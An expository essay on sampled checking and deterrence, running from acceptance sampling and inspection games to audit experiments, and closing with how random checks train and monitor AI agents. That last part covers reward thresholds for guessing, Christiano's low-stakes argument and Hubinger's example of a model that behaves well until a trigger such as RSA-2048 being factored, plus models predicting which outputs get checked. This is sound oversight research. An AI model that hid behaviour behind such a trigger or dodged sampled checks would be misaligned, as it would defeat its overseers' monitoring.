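At a steady error rate of 2%, the reviewer checks about 23% of the records, and about 1.5% of all records remain wrong. If each check takes 2 minutes and each missed error takes up 60, the plan takes about 1,390 minutes per 1,000 records, compared with 1,200 for no checking. At a 10% error rate, it takes about 2,180 minutes, compared with 6,000 for no checking. The plan always takes somewhat more time than the better choice between checking everything and checking nothing, but the client doesn't have to know in advance which is better. As long as the agent's error rate is steady, the remaining error rate also stays at or below about 2.2%, however high or low the agent's rate is.

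These are long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found that the formulas were very good approximations for production runs of at least 2,000 items. In a single batch of 1,000 records at 2%, the reviewer would check about 29% on average, because she starts by checking everything.

The plan is also sensitive to missed errors. A reviewer who catches only 70% of them will reach 50 apparently sound records sooner and return to full checking less often, so she will seem to need fewer checks than a better reviewer. If 2% of the records contain errors, she will check about 18% of the records and leave 1.7% wrong.

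SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* notes that the same procedure works for whole batches. The client inspects every batch until several in a row pass, and after that inspects only some.

### Stricter plans after bad batches

ISO's standard for batch sampling is less drastic. The client starts with a normal acceptance plan, switches to a tightened plan when quality falls, and can switch to a reduced plan when quality stays good. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, analyses a system in which the client tightens the plan after rejecting two batches out of five and returns to normal after accepting five in a row.

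The chapter's example uses batches of 151 to 280 items and an acceptance quality limit of 1%. The normal plan checks 50 items and the tightened plan checks 80, and both allow one error. By the chapter's formulas, an agent with an error rate of 0.5% would have about 1% of its batches under the tightened plan. The share would be 17% at an error rate of 1% and about 85% at 2%. The client therefore checks more of a less accurate agent's work without having to estimate its error rate.

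The switch can be slow, though. An agent with a 2% error rate would deliver about nine batches on average before the client tightened the plan, which is more than two months if the batches are weekly. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the switch would take only about two batches. These rules suit a gradual decline in quality or a very large jump, but other checks are needed to catch a moderate fault quickly.

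A client can relax the plan only after a run of good results. Under a normal plan that allows no errors or one error, each accepted batch adds 2 to a running score, and a rejected batch resets it to zero. A high enough score can lead to the reduced plan. The 2026 edition adds a further step, skipping some randomly chosen batches. ISO also provides for abandoning sampling if quality gets bad enough.

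*Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that both sides lose their protection if they use the plans but ignore the switching rules. A client who sets a checking rate once and never changes it could easily make this mistake.

ISO intends the standard for one producer that uses one production process. Quality Magazine notes that "supplier" in the revised rules includes internal suppliers, so a company could probably apply the rules to its own AI agents. But a new model or rewritten instructions arguably make a new process, so the client should then return to normal inspection and restart the score, even if the agent has kept its name.

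Clients should also judge an agent by errors per check rather than total errors found. Deming describes a company that reduced its recorded defects by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors, which worked only until defective products started coming back with claims.

### After the reviewer finds an error

Repairing an error does not settle what it implies about the rest of the work. Western Electric's quality handbook distinguishes checks used to decide whether to accept a product from checks used to decide whether to change the process that makes it. A single wrong record can be relevant to both decisions.

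Deming divides the causes of trouble into *special causes*, which belong to a particular worker or machine, and *faults of the system*, which affect everyone in it. A new template from one supplier, which the agent misreads, behaves like a special cause. Blurred scans and vague instructions are faults of the system. He thinks people lose money both by adjusting a process they should leave alone and by failing to adjust one that needs it.

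A control chart helps reviewers decide whether the errors in a sample call for a response. If the agent's usual error rate is 2%, a sample of 50 contains one error on average, with a standard deviation of about one. Quality engineers commonly set the limit three standard deviations above the average, so four or more errors here would suggest that the error rate has probably risen. An agent whose error rate hadn't changed would still reach four errors by chance in about 1.5% of batches. If a fault raised the rate to 10%, about 76% of batches would reach the limit. By this standard, two errors in a sample are no reason to rewrite the agent's instructions.

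The kind of error can be informative even when the number of errors isn't. Suppose the reviewer finds an invoice record with the day and month swapped. She can check three more from the same supplier. If the agent has swapped the dates on half of that supplier's 20 invoices, she has about an 88% chance of finding another. If she finds one, she should check all 20 and look for the cause. If the three are correct, the extra checks have taken only six minutes. She should leave the extra checks out of her estimate of the error rate, because she chose them expecting errors.

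Checking a larger random sample is more useful when the error, such as a misread digit, isn't obviously related to others and the client still has to decide whether to accept the batch. The client should plan for this larger sample before drawing the first one, as in a two-stage acceptance plan.

If the batch fails, someone has to check all of it or redo it. Asking the same agent to try again with the same instructions will often reproduce the same faults. A bad batch can also pass by chance if it is resubmitted enough times. If the agent resubmits a batch with 20 errors unchanged and the reviewer draws a new sample of 50 each time, there is a 73% chance of a clean sample within three attempts. The client should therefore ask what has changed before accepting a resubmitted batch for review.

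### Faults that repeat

A modest checking rate is easiest to justify when errors come from a repeating fault that the client can fix after one discovery. Suppose the reviewer checks a random 5% of records as they come out. Each wrong record has a 5% chance of being checked and exposing the fault, so by the time the reviewer catches one, the agent has produced 20 wrong records on average, including that one. That average is the same whether the fault occurs once a week or a hundred times a day.

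The average number of wrong records a fault produces before the reviewer catches it is one divided by the probability of detecting each error. That is 100 records at a 1% checking rate with a perfect reviewer, and about 29 at 5% with a reviewer who catches 70% of errors. A client can also set the rate from the number of wrong records of one kind it would tolerate. If that number is 20, a perfect reviewer can check 5%. The client should allow for bad luck, since at that rate about one fault in twenty would produce 58 or more wrong records before the reviewer caught it.

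The timing of the checks matters too. Suppose the agent produces 200 records a day, and on Monday morning it develops a fault that spoils 10% of them. If the reviewer checks 50 of the week's records on Friday evening, she will almost certainly find the fault, but by then the agent will have produced 100 wrong records. If she checks ten at the end of each day, she will find it after about a day and a half on average, when the agent has produced about 30 wrong records. Hall, Young and colleagues (2008) treat a similar problem in chip factories, choosing how often to inspect by weighing the cost of inspection against its power to detect a fault and the product lost before the fault is found.

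Checking 5% of the records is much less effective against unrelated errors, because finding one doesn't help the reviewer locate the others. If there are 20 such errors a week, she finds and repairs about ten of the 200 that occur over ten weeks.

Even for repeated faults, checking a sample is useful only if the reviewer can recognise the fault, someone finds its cause and corrects it, and the early errors are tolerable. For example, a check that would probably catch the twentieth wrong payment is not enough if the first would ruin the client.

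To reduce unrelated errors, the client usually has to change the system that produces them. Deming wrote that acceptance sampling "does not build quality that is not already there", and that removing special causes still leaves the system unimproved. He attributed about 85% of the trouble he had seen to the system, though he meant the figure only as a rough indication. For the invoices, better scans, clearer instructions or a better model might prevent more errors than extra checks would catch. The reviewer's old samples can help the client choose among these. Twenty batches would yield about 20 errors, and if 15 of them involved handwritten totals, the client would know to start with those.

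### Stopping work after a failed audit

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a much stronger response to a failed check. Their comprehension audits are for companies that use AI to do AI research. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to answer questions. They get little notice, so they can't easily learn overnight what they should have understood when they approved the work.

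If the staff can't explain an important part of the work, they fail the audit. The company must then pause development of that work and the release of any system that depends on it until the staff can show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. For smaller gaps, the auditors can give a conditional pass with a deadline. The work stays on hold until the audit meeting happens, so a company can't avoid a pause by delaying the meeting.

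The formula used for the invoice sample sizes also gives the number of audits. If staff would fail an audit on 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 as a modest number for a quarter. Auditors could also pick work that looks risky and drop some of those audits after reading the documents, but they would have to carry out any audit chosen at random for statistical purposes.

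Seventeen audits suit their intended purpose of detecting a general loss of understanding across a company, but they are much weaker at detecting rarer gaps. If staff would fail on 5% of the work, 17 random audits would find no failures about 42% of the time. Even if staff pass all 17, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 16%. These calculations assume that auditors recognise every failure and that failures are independent. Independence is doubtful if most of the audits involve the same few teams.

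People could be reluctant to use such a severe response. A failed audit might delay an expensive release, so managers would have a strong reason to press for a pass. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest independent auditors, an appeals board and, ideally, a legal requirement. They also want no one to be disciplined for failing an audit, so that staff have less reason to hide what they don't know.

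These audits are still a proposal. Nobody has tested them at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their own grading standards as immature. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither commitment covers tests of what staff understand. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues suggest could test whether auditors can measure understanding reliably. It could not test whether a company would halt an important project after a failed audit, because the pilot would not bind the company to stop anything.

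## When a modest chance of detection deters people and firms

The comprehension audits combine a few checks with a severe penalty for failing one. Since the 1960s, economists have studied when this combination changes behaviour. It depends on what people gain from a shortcut and what they lose if caught. Suppose a human contractor fills in the 1,000 records instead of an AI agent. When a scan is hard to read, he can phone the supplier for the right value or save time by guessing.

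### The break-even chance

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. People do it when they expect more from it than from spending their time in some other way. If Y is the income from an offence, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment in money terms, the offender's expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

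where U measures how much the offender values a given income.

For a contractor who cares only about his average earnings, this reduces to simple arithmetic. Let g be what a guess is worth to him if the client misses it, and F what he loses if the client catches it. Becker's f is then g + F, because a contractor who gets caught loses the gain as well. On average, a guess earns him (1 − p)g − pF, which is zero or less once

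p ≥ g/(g + F)

Here p is the probability that a given error is detected. If a guess saves $10 of work and discovery costs $90, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter guessing. A reviewer who recognises only half of the guesses she sees has to check 20% of the records to reach that 10%.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability needed | Share to check at 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
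| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

A perfect reviewer who checks 50 of the 1,000 records therefore deters guessing only if the penalty is at least 19 times the gain. Low sensitivity also limits how much checking can deter. If the reviewer recognises only half of the guesses, a penalty smaller than the gain won't deter the contractor, even if the reviewer reads every record.

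The threshold also depends on how much work it takes to cover up a shortcut. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) applies the same condition to AI agents that have to justify their proposals, and includes the work of writing the justification. By the paper's payoff formulas, the threshold falls when a misleading explanation takes more work to write than an honest one. (The printed condition swaps these two quantities by mistake.) If inventing a plausible source for a guess takes $5 more work than citing a real one, the threshold in the example drops from 10% to 5%. Asking the contractor to note where each value came from could therefore halve the checking needed.

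### Why not check almost nothing and punish severely?

The formula suggests that a client can replace checks with bigger penalties. Becker points out that catching people takes police, judges and juries, so lowering the chance of conviction and making the punishment heavier seems to save money. He thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted criminals harshly but convicted few. If offenders neither seek nor avoid risk, the best policy in his model is a chance of detection close to zero and an enormous punishment.

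But people may not be indifferent to risk. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 costs the same on average as a 10% chance of losing $1,000, yet someone who likes risk will mind the 1% chance less. Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, based on US state data for seven serious crimes, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the punishment did. He takes this as a sign that offenders like risk. The estimates are old, though, and are only correlations. High crime may overload a state's police and courts so that they convict a smaller share of offenders, which would make conviction look like a stronger deterrent than it is.

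Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Similarly, a manager who has threatened to end a $100,000 contract over one guessed postcode probably won't do it, and the contractor can work this out.

### What repetition adds

If the contractor guesses in 60 records and each guess has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that all 60 go undetected is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so someone who guesses habitually will almost certainly get caught.

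This doesn't deter him by itself. If the client ends the contract at the first discovery, the contractor loses F. He gets away with 19 guesses on average before that, so guessing pays if 19g is more than F. A single guess with a 5% chance of detection pays under the same condition.

Repetition helps the client much more when one discovery leads to the others. With the same $10 gain and $90 penalty, and 50 of 1,000 records checked, each guess earns the contractor $5 on average, so 20 guesses earn him $100. If the client instead searches the whole batch after finding one guess, and charges $90 for every guess in it, guessing stops being profitable on average when the chance of finding at least one guess reaches 10%. That chance is just under 10% for two guesses and 14% for three, so the contractor can still profit from one or two guesses but loses on average from three or more. With 20 guesses,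 he loses about $1,090 on average.

The client pays for the full search only after finding a guess in the sample. This is probably the cheapest way to make a 5% sample deter people, provided they know about the full search beforehand and it would find the other guesses.

### Where the argument breaks down

Most penalties are limited. A contractor who is caught can lose his contract and some of his reputation, but usually not much more. If those are worth $9,000 to him, and he keeps the gain from a shortcut only when he isn't caught, a 10% chance of detection deters a shortcut worth $1,000. A shortcut worth $9,000 needs a 50% chance, and one worth $81,000 needs 90%. A person who plans a single large theft also leaves no pattern of smaller ones for the client to find.

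Monetary-unit sampling deals with part of this problem. If the reviewer selects one dollar in every $20,000, a bogus payment of g dollars (up to $20,000) has a g/20,000 chance of selection. By the formula above, the contractor gains nothing on average from the payment if g + F is at least $20,000. If being caught costs the contractor $20,000 or more, no bogus payment of any size is worth making, as long as the reviewer recognises it when it is selected. If being caught costs only $9,000, the method deters bogus payments of $11,000 or more but not smaller ones.

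False accusations weaken deterrence because they punish honest work as well. Suppose the reviewer recognises half of the guesses, but also wrongly accuses the contractor over 2% of the sound records she checks. If F is nine times g, she has to check 20.7% of the records to deter guessing, only slightly more than the 20% needed without false accusations. But an honest contractor would face about four false accusations per 1,000 records, which together would cost him 37 times what one guess would have saved. He'll want a higher fee, or he'll work for someone else. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter on inspection theory, also points out that avoiding false alarms is in both sides' interest. The client should confirm each suspected guess against the invoice before penalising anyone.

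A violation can also be detected too late to matter. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies agreements with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the purpose of the agreement. A payment to the wrong account also has a critical time, since the money may be unrecoverable within days. Delay also weakens the penalty. If there is an even chance that the contractor will be out of reach by the time the reviewer finds his guess, the client needs a 20% chance of finding it, instead of 10%, to deter him.

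The contractor also acts on what he thinks the chance of detection is, which may differ from the real chance. When the client checks 5% of records at random, there is about a 50% chance that none of the first 13 records will be checked, so a new contractor could easily conclude that nobody looks at his work.

### Spot-checking people who grade

Often a shortcut's only gain is the effort it saves, and a spot check may not reveal that anyone took it. Suppose the client pays a grader to mark each of the 1,000 records "right" or "wrong", which takes 2 minutes a record when done properly. If he marks every record "right" without looking, only 20 of his marks are wrong.

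Suppose a supervisor then re-examines a random 50 of his marks. Any record he skipped has a 5% chance of being re-examined and a 2% chance of being marked wrongly, so he has a 0.1% chance of being caught for skipping it. To deter him, each wrong mark the supervisor finds would have to cost him 999 times the effort he saved, or about 33 hours' pay.

Seeded errors are much better for this purpose. If the client mixes 50 known errors into the 1,000 records, each record the grader skips has a 4.8% chance of being one of them. The necessary penalty falls to 20 times the effort saved, or 40 minutes' pay. Seeds work better because a grader who skips one always gets it wrong. But careful graders miss some seeds too, so requiring graders to find a set share of them would be fairer than charging for every miss.

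### The inspection game

So far, the client has fixed a checking rate and the contractor has responded to it. Often the client doesn't announce a rate, so each side has to anticipate the other. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of this situation. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who verifies that another party, the inspectee, keeps to the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as reliably and early as possible. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to the analysis of arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

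A simple version uses figures from the running example. A check takes the client 2 minutes, and a wrong record that gets through wastes 60. The contractor gains $10 from a guess if the client doesn't check it and loses $90 if the client does. This version assumes that every guess is wrong and that a check always catches it.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the client never checks, the contractor will always guess, so the client should check everything. If the client checks everything, the contractor will stop guessing, so the checks waste the client's time. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random. The client checks 10% of the records, which leaves the contractor indifferent between guessing and working honestly. The contractor guesses in 2/60, or 3.3%, of the records, which leaves the client indifferent between checking and not checking. Deming's rule switches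 from checking nothing to checking everything at the same 3.3%.

Now suppose the penalty doubles to $180. The client needs to check only 5.3% of the records to keep the contractor indifferent. But the contractor still guesses in 3.3% of them, because that figure depends only on how much time the client loses to a check or a missed error. If he guessed less often, the client would stop checking. A harsher penalty therefore reduces checking but not cheating. The client doesn't save time either, since checks and missed errors together still take an average of 2 minutes a record.

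This result depends on who receives the fine. If the client keeps it, catching a guess is worth more to the client, so checking is worthwhile even when guessing is less common. In that case, harsher fines do reduce guessing.

### Committing to a rate

The client can do much better by announcing a checking rate and keeping to it, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. If the client commits to checking slightly more than 10% of records, the contractor does best by never guessing. The client then spends about 0.2 minutes a record instead of 2. Commitment also makes a harsher penalty useful again, because doubling the penalty roughly halves the checking the client needs to promise.

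The client checks about as often in both cases, but the contractor can now rely on the checks continuing even if he behaves. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same pattern in games with many rounds. An inspector who commits in advance can use the same random schedule as one who doesn't, but the inspectee then acts legally for as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes cheating. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, allow for false alarms and also find that the inspectee acts legally, though only under what they call reasonable assumptions.

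The condition "as long as inspections remain" matters because the inspector in these games has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. Suppose a client places five checks at random among 20 weekly batches. If the contractor can see each check happen, he knows after the fifth that the remaining batches, 2.5 on average, will go unchecked. The client can avoid this by making a separate random draw each week, with a one in four chance of a check. This makes the workload less predictable, since the client might end up making two checks or nine.

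The commitment to check can be hard to keep because it looks like a waste of money when it works. Once the contractor stops guessing, the checks find nothing, and a manager who needs to save time will want to cut them. But if the contractor notices the cut, he has a reason to start guessing again. The client could make the commitment more believable by writing the checking rate into the contract, paying the reviewer in advance and letting the contractor see the random draws after each batch.

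### Random inspection in contracts

Two recent papers apply these ideas to contracts and audits, and both run into trouble at the point where checking becomes very cheap.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers firms that sell access to AI models. The buyer can't see which model produced an answer, so the seller can save money by using a worse one. The buyer gets a rough signal of quality for free, such as the answer's length, and can then pay for a closer inspection. The seller's pay can depend on the results but can never be negative, so the buyer can't impose fines.

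In one of their examples, put into dollars, a good model costs the seller $1 to run and gives the buyer $2 of value. A bad model costs nothing to run and is worthless. An inspection costs $1 and reveals which model the seller used. If the buyer always inspects, the seller's $1 and the inspection's $1 use up all the value. If the buyer instead inspects 10% of the time and pays $10 only when an inspection finds the good model, the seller still receives $1 on average, inspections cost 10 cents on average, and the buyer keeps 90 cents. With a 1% chance of inspection and a $100 payment, the buyer keeps 99 cents.

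A lower inspection rate with a larger payment is always slightly better, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose two restrictions, either of which ensures a best contract exists. One is that the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate. The other is that the seller can't earn more after an inspection than without one.

The second restriction makes modest checking rates much less effective in the example. For a 10% chance of inspection to deter the seller, he must have $10 to lose on each job, so the buyer would have to pay $10 for an answer worth $2. Random inspection then has no advantage over inspecting every job unless inspections are expensive enough. If each inspection costs $4, inspecting half the jobs and paying $2 for each job that doesn't fail inspection costs the buyer an average of $4 a job, while inspecting them all and paying $1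 costs $5. Saig and colleagues prove that, under either restriction, random inspection never leaves the buyer worse off and sometimes helps. But a client who can't fine the maker has to give the maker something to lose, usually by paying more than the work costs.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may lie to get a benefit or a loan. In their model, an agency commits to a chance of auditing each kind of claim and fines those it catches lying. Someone entitled to nothing has no reason to file a false claim if the chance of an audit is higher than the payment divided by the total penalty. If the penalty is ten times the payment, the threshold is 10%. Das and colleagues mention that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. By this rule, deterring them would require audit rates of 10% to 20%.

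The other example is Virginia, where drivers who evade a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, a 4.8% chance of detection deters a driver from evading a $5 toll, but deterring evasion of a $50 toll would take a 33% chance. A flat fee suits small violations of similar size. When the gains vary, the agency has to audit larger claims more often or make the fine grow with the claim.

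Das and colleagues also assume that people who are indifferent between several choices make the one that hurts the agency most. An agency that sets its audit rate exactly at the threshold could therefore face widespread lying. Any higher rate works, even by a small margin, so an exact best policy may not exist here either. In practice, a client who isn't sure of the contractor's gains and losses should leave a much larger margin.

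In this model, harsher penalties and cheaper audits provably can only help the agency. This result differs from that of the simple inspection game because the agency commits to its audit rates and keeps the fines. Under some further assumptions, the agency also gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the claims that come in, so it can set the rates in advance.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

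Field experiments show how much people respond to the threat of an audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the national audit agency. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Auditors visited one of these villages in each subdistrict early on to show that the threat was real, then audited all of them after construction ended.

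Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some material always gets lost, he also built four short test roads to find out how much is lost when nobody steals.

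On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, which implies that roughly 28% was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit and 20% in villages that expected one. This is strong evidence that auditing deters theft, because villages were randomly assigned to the certain audits and the measurement didn't rely on the auditors.

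The evidence from these villages is less encouraging about small chances of detection. By the break-even formula, a 4% chance deters theft only if the loss from being caught is at least 24 times the gain. The penalties in these villages were much milder. Auditors read their findings to a public meeting, and officials who had stolen might have to return the money in front of their neighbours, but prosecutions were rare. The gains were also large compared with legitimate pay. The people who ran a project earned about $51 each for the whole job, while 24% of a typical $8,800 budget is about $2,100.

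A fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Olken's explanation is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults and rarely found evidence that would prove theft. Sensitivity therefore stayed low even though the sampling fraction rose from 4% to 100%. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some of the wrongdoing may have taken another form.

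Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. Hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending raised attendance by about 40%, but the overall reduction in missing money was small and could have been due to chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch. But each villager could leave it to others to watch the sand and gravel, which made up most of the cost.

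### Auditing Danish taxpayers

The Danish tax authority has much better information than the Indonesian auditors had. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

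Taxpayers evaded very little overall, but the rate varied greatly depending on who reported the income. The working paper *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall rate works out at about 2%.

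A digest of the study, NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall rate more to this reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. Taxpayers who hide a salary that their employer has already reported are almost certain to be caught. A client who wants honest records might therefore gain more from an independent copy of the data, such as totals sent directly by the suppliers, than from doubling the sample.

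Audits also led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, which Kleven and colleagues interpret as a sign that being audited had raised their estimate of the chance of detection. The threatening letters had a similar effect, which was larger when the letter stated a higher chance. A letter costs far less than an audit, so telling people the checking rate seems well worth doing when the real rate is higher than they think. It could have the opposite effect if the real rate is lower.

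### How far this supports a modest rate

Both experiments show that people cheat less when they expect more checking, but neither compared a rate of 5% or 10% with no checking. Olken compared a 4% chance of being checked with a 100% chance, and the NBER digest describes the Danish letters as announcing high probabilities. Estimating the effect of a 10% rate by interpolating between 4% and 100% would be a guess, because people might respond sharply to changes near their own break-even point and hardly at all to changes elsewhere.

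The Gujarat pollution experiment comes closest to testing a modest rate of checking, since technicians repeated only about a fifth of the auditors' readings. But the auditors' pay changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the re-checks.

The case that a modest chance of detection deters people and firms rests more on the arithmetic than on field evidence. It is most convincing when the shortcuts are small and repeated, whoever takes them knows the checking rate and has a valuable contract to lose, and the reviewer can recognise a shortcut and will search all the work after finding one. A client could reasonably rely on a 10% check to stop a contractor from guessing at postcodes, but the check is a poor defence against a contractor who can divert one large payment and disappear.

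## Whether sampled checks deter or correct AI systems

Unlike a contractor, an AI agent has no money or reputation to lose if it is caught guessing, so a sampled check changes its later work only if someone acts on the result. A developer can train the model on the reviewer's findings, or a client can tell the model that someone will check its work. The penalty can also fall on the person or firm responsible for the work, who may then supervise the agent more closely.

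### Training on checked work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose the invoice agent comes to an illegible field. Reporting it as illegible earns 0. A guess earns 1 if it goes undetected and loses 9 if the reviewer catches it. Training makes guessing more common if the reviewer catches fewer than 10% of guesses, and rarer if she catches more. This is the same threshold, g/(g + F), as for the human contractor.

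Sampled checks can change a model's behaviour through training even if the prospect of a check has no effect on it. If the model guesses with probability x, a basic training step changes its tendency to guess by an amount proportional to x(1 − x) times the difference in average reward between guessing and reporting. Training therefore favours whichever has the higher average reward. Because of the x(1 − x) factor, training acts slowly on rare behaviour. For the same difference in reward, it acts about 25 times more slowly on a shortcut the model takes 1% of the time than on one it takes half the time.

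The contractor keeps the gain from every unchecked guess, but in training the developer decides what unchecked outputs earn and can leave them out. If they are left out, a perfect reviewer catches every guess in the training data, so guesses lose 9 on average however small the sample is. Checking 5% of the records then pushes the model in the same direction as checking all of them, with a twentieth of the examples. The threshold now applies only to the reviewer's sensitivity, and guessing spreads if she recognises fewer than 10% of the guesses she checks.

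The developer who counts unchecked work as correct loses this advantage, and a bigger penalty may not make up for it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that seven of eight attempts report that the field is illegible and one guesses. If the guess earns 1, its rescaled reward is +2.6. If the reviewer catches the guess, its rescaled reward is −2.6, whether the penalty is 9 or 900. In groups like this one, guessing becomes rarer only if the reviewer catches more than half of the guesses. The developer can avoid this problem by checking all eight attempts at 5% of the records and training only on those records.

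### When the average is good enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the best-known argument for training on a random sample. In his 2020 proposal, *Learning the prior*, people answer a random selection of questions from a large pool. A model learns to predict their answers, then answers the remaining questions. The questions it learns from are typical of the pool, so its average performance should carry over to the rest.

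Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when good average behaviour is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that all that counts is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer can then train on decisions as they come up, without having to anticipate the difficult ones. If a supplier changes its invoice template, the agent will do badly for a while, but retraining will correct it, and by assumption the errors made in the meantime will do little harm.

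Christiano also states this as a bound. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the number of decisions before the system can learn from a given result, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is a total loss of at most roughly ρk√T, compared with a system that does what its users want. A hundred times as many decisions would then raise the limit on total loss tenfold, so the limit on average loss per decision would fall to a tenth.

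To justify the bound, Christiano values each decision by how well things would go if a well-behaved system made every later decision. He then swaps the well-behaved system's decisions for the real system's, one at a time. The losses from these swaps add up to the total loss, so training that improves each decision also reduces the total. A known theorem gives the √T in the bound for simple (convex) learning problems. There is no such proof for neural networks, though Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar.

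Even if the bound holds, it can take a long time to become useful. The total loss can never exceed ρT, so a limit of ρk√T is tighter only when T is larger than k². If the agent completes 1,000 records before it can learn from a check, the limit becomes useful only after about a million records. Real training may do much better than the worst case, but frequent retraining still helps.

The argument also requires a good objective, which Christiano considers the main difficulty. For the invoices, the reviewer must be able to tell a good record from a bad one. He adds that low-stakes decisions aren't necessarily safe, because a situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

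Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different problem in the comments on *Learning the prior*. Suppose a model trains on N answers and then gives 10N more. Each time, it could give a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N). There is a 90% chance that no such answer appears in training, and a 63% chance that at least one appears afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method bounds only average quality and that failures too rare to show up in training need another remedy. But he argued that without his method, a developer wouldn't even get good behaviour on average.

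For the 1,000 records, training on a sample can therefore take care of misspelt street names, while the client still checks every payment.

### Random checks while the system is in use

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that the resemblance between training data and later work can't provide the guarantee, because the two always differ somehow. For instance, a model could behave well until someone factors RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it yet. No training example could contain the factors, so training would never reveal the bad behaviour.

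Hubinger thinks it helps to be able to check any answer and to choose at random which ones to check while the system is in use. The checked answers are then a fair sample of how the model behaves now, whatever data it trained on. Suppose some event makes the invoice agent start altering every payment. A reviewer who still checks a random 5% of payments will catch it after 20 altered payments on average, while one who stopped checking after a successful trial won't catch it.

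Hubinger accepts that checking a random sample gives assurance about average behaviour, not the worst case. It also fails if the model can predict which answers the reviewer will check, though he doesn't expect true randomness to be hard to get. The hardest condition to meet is that someone must be able to check every kind of answer the model gives.

One commenter objected that this is just the standard practice of testing a model on randomly chosen data it hasn't trained on. By the end of the exchange, the commenter and Hubinger largely agreed that training on data that resembles the real work makes the model good at it, and that testing on such data makes the test result trustworthy. They still differed over Hubinger's suggestion that a checker could accept a convincing justification instead of working out the answer. The commenter pointed out that people can find a wrong answer convincing,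 which is a strong objection because training against such a checker would reward persuasive errors.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's economics of crime to AI training. A solver model produces answers, and an auditor model decides which to challenge. The paper assumes that, after earlier training, the solver still gains something from giving a plausible wrong answer. In the simplest version, if the penalty for failing an audit is ten times that gain, the solver breaks even on a wrong answer when the chance of an audit is 10%.

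Imperfect checking raises the break-even chance. If the checker rejects 70% of the wrong answers it examines and 2% of the right ones, the break-even chance becomes 10%/(0.70 − 0.02), or 14.7%. If the solver also gives a wrong answer 10% of the time when aiming for a right one, and a right answer 10% of the time when aiming for a wrong one, the break-even chance rises to 18.4% by the paper's formula.

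The auditor also learns from rewards, so the same problem arises as in the inspection game. As the solver improves, the auditor finds fewer errors and its incentive to check weakens. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing both models' rewards as training progresses.

They tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver wrote code or declined to answer. The auditor read the code and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. The benchmark's own tests showed whether the code was correct. Over 80 rounds of training, a controller chose among eight tables of rewards, favouring those that had led to better results on separate problems. It counted correct, unchallenged code as the best result and wrong code that the auditor missed as the worst.

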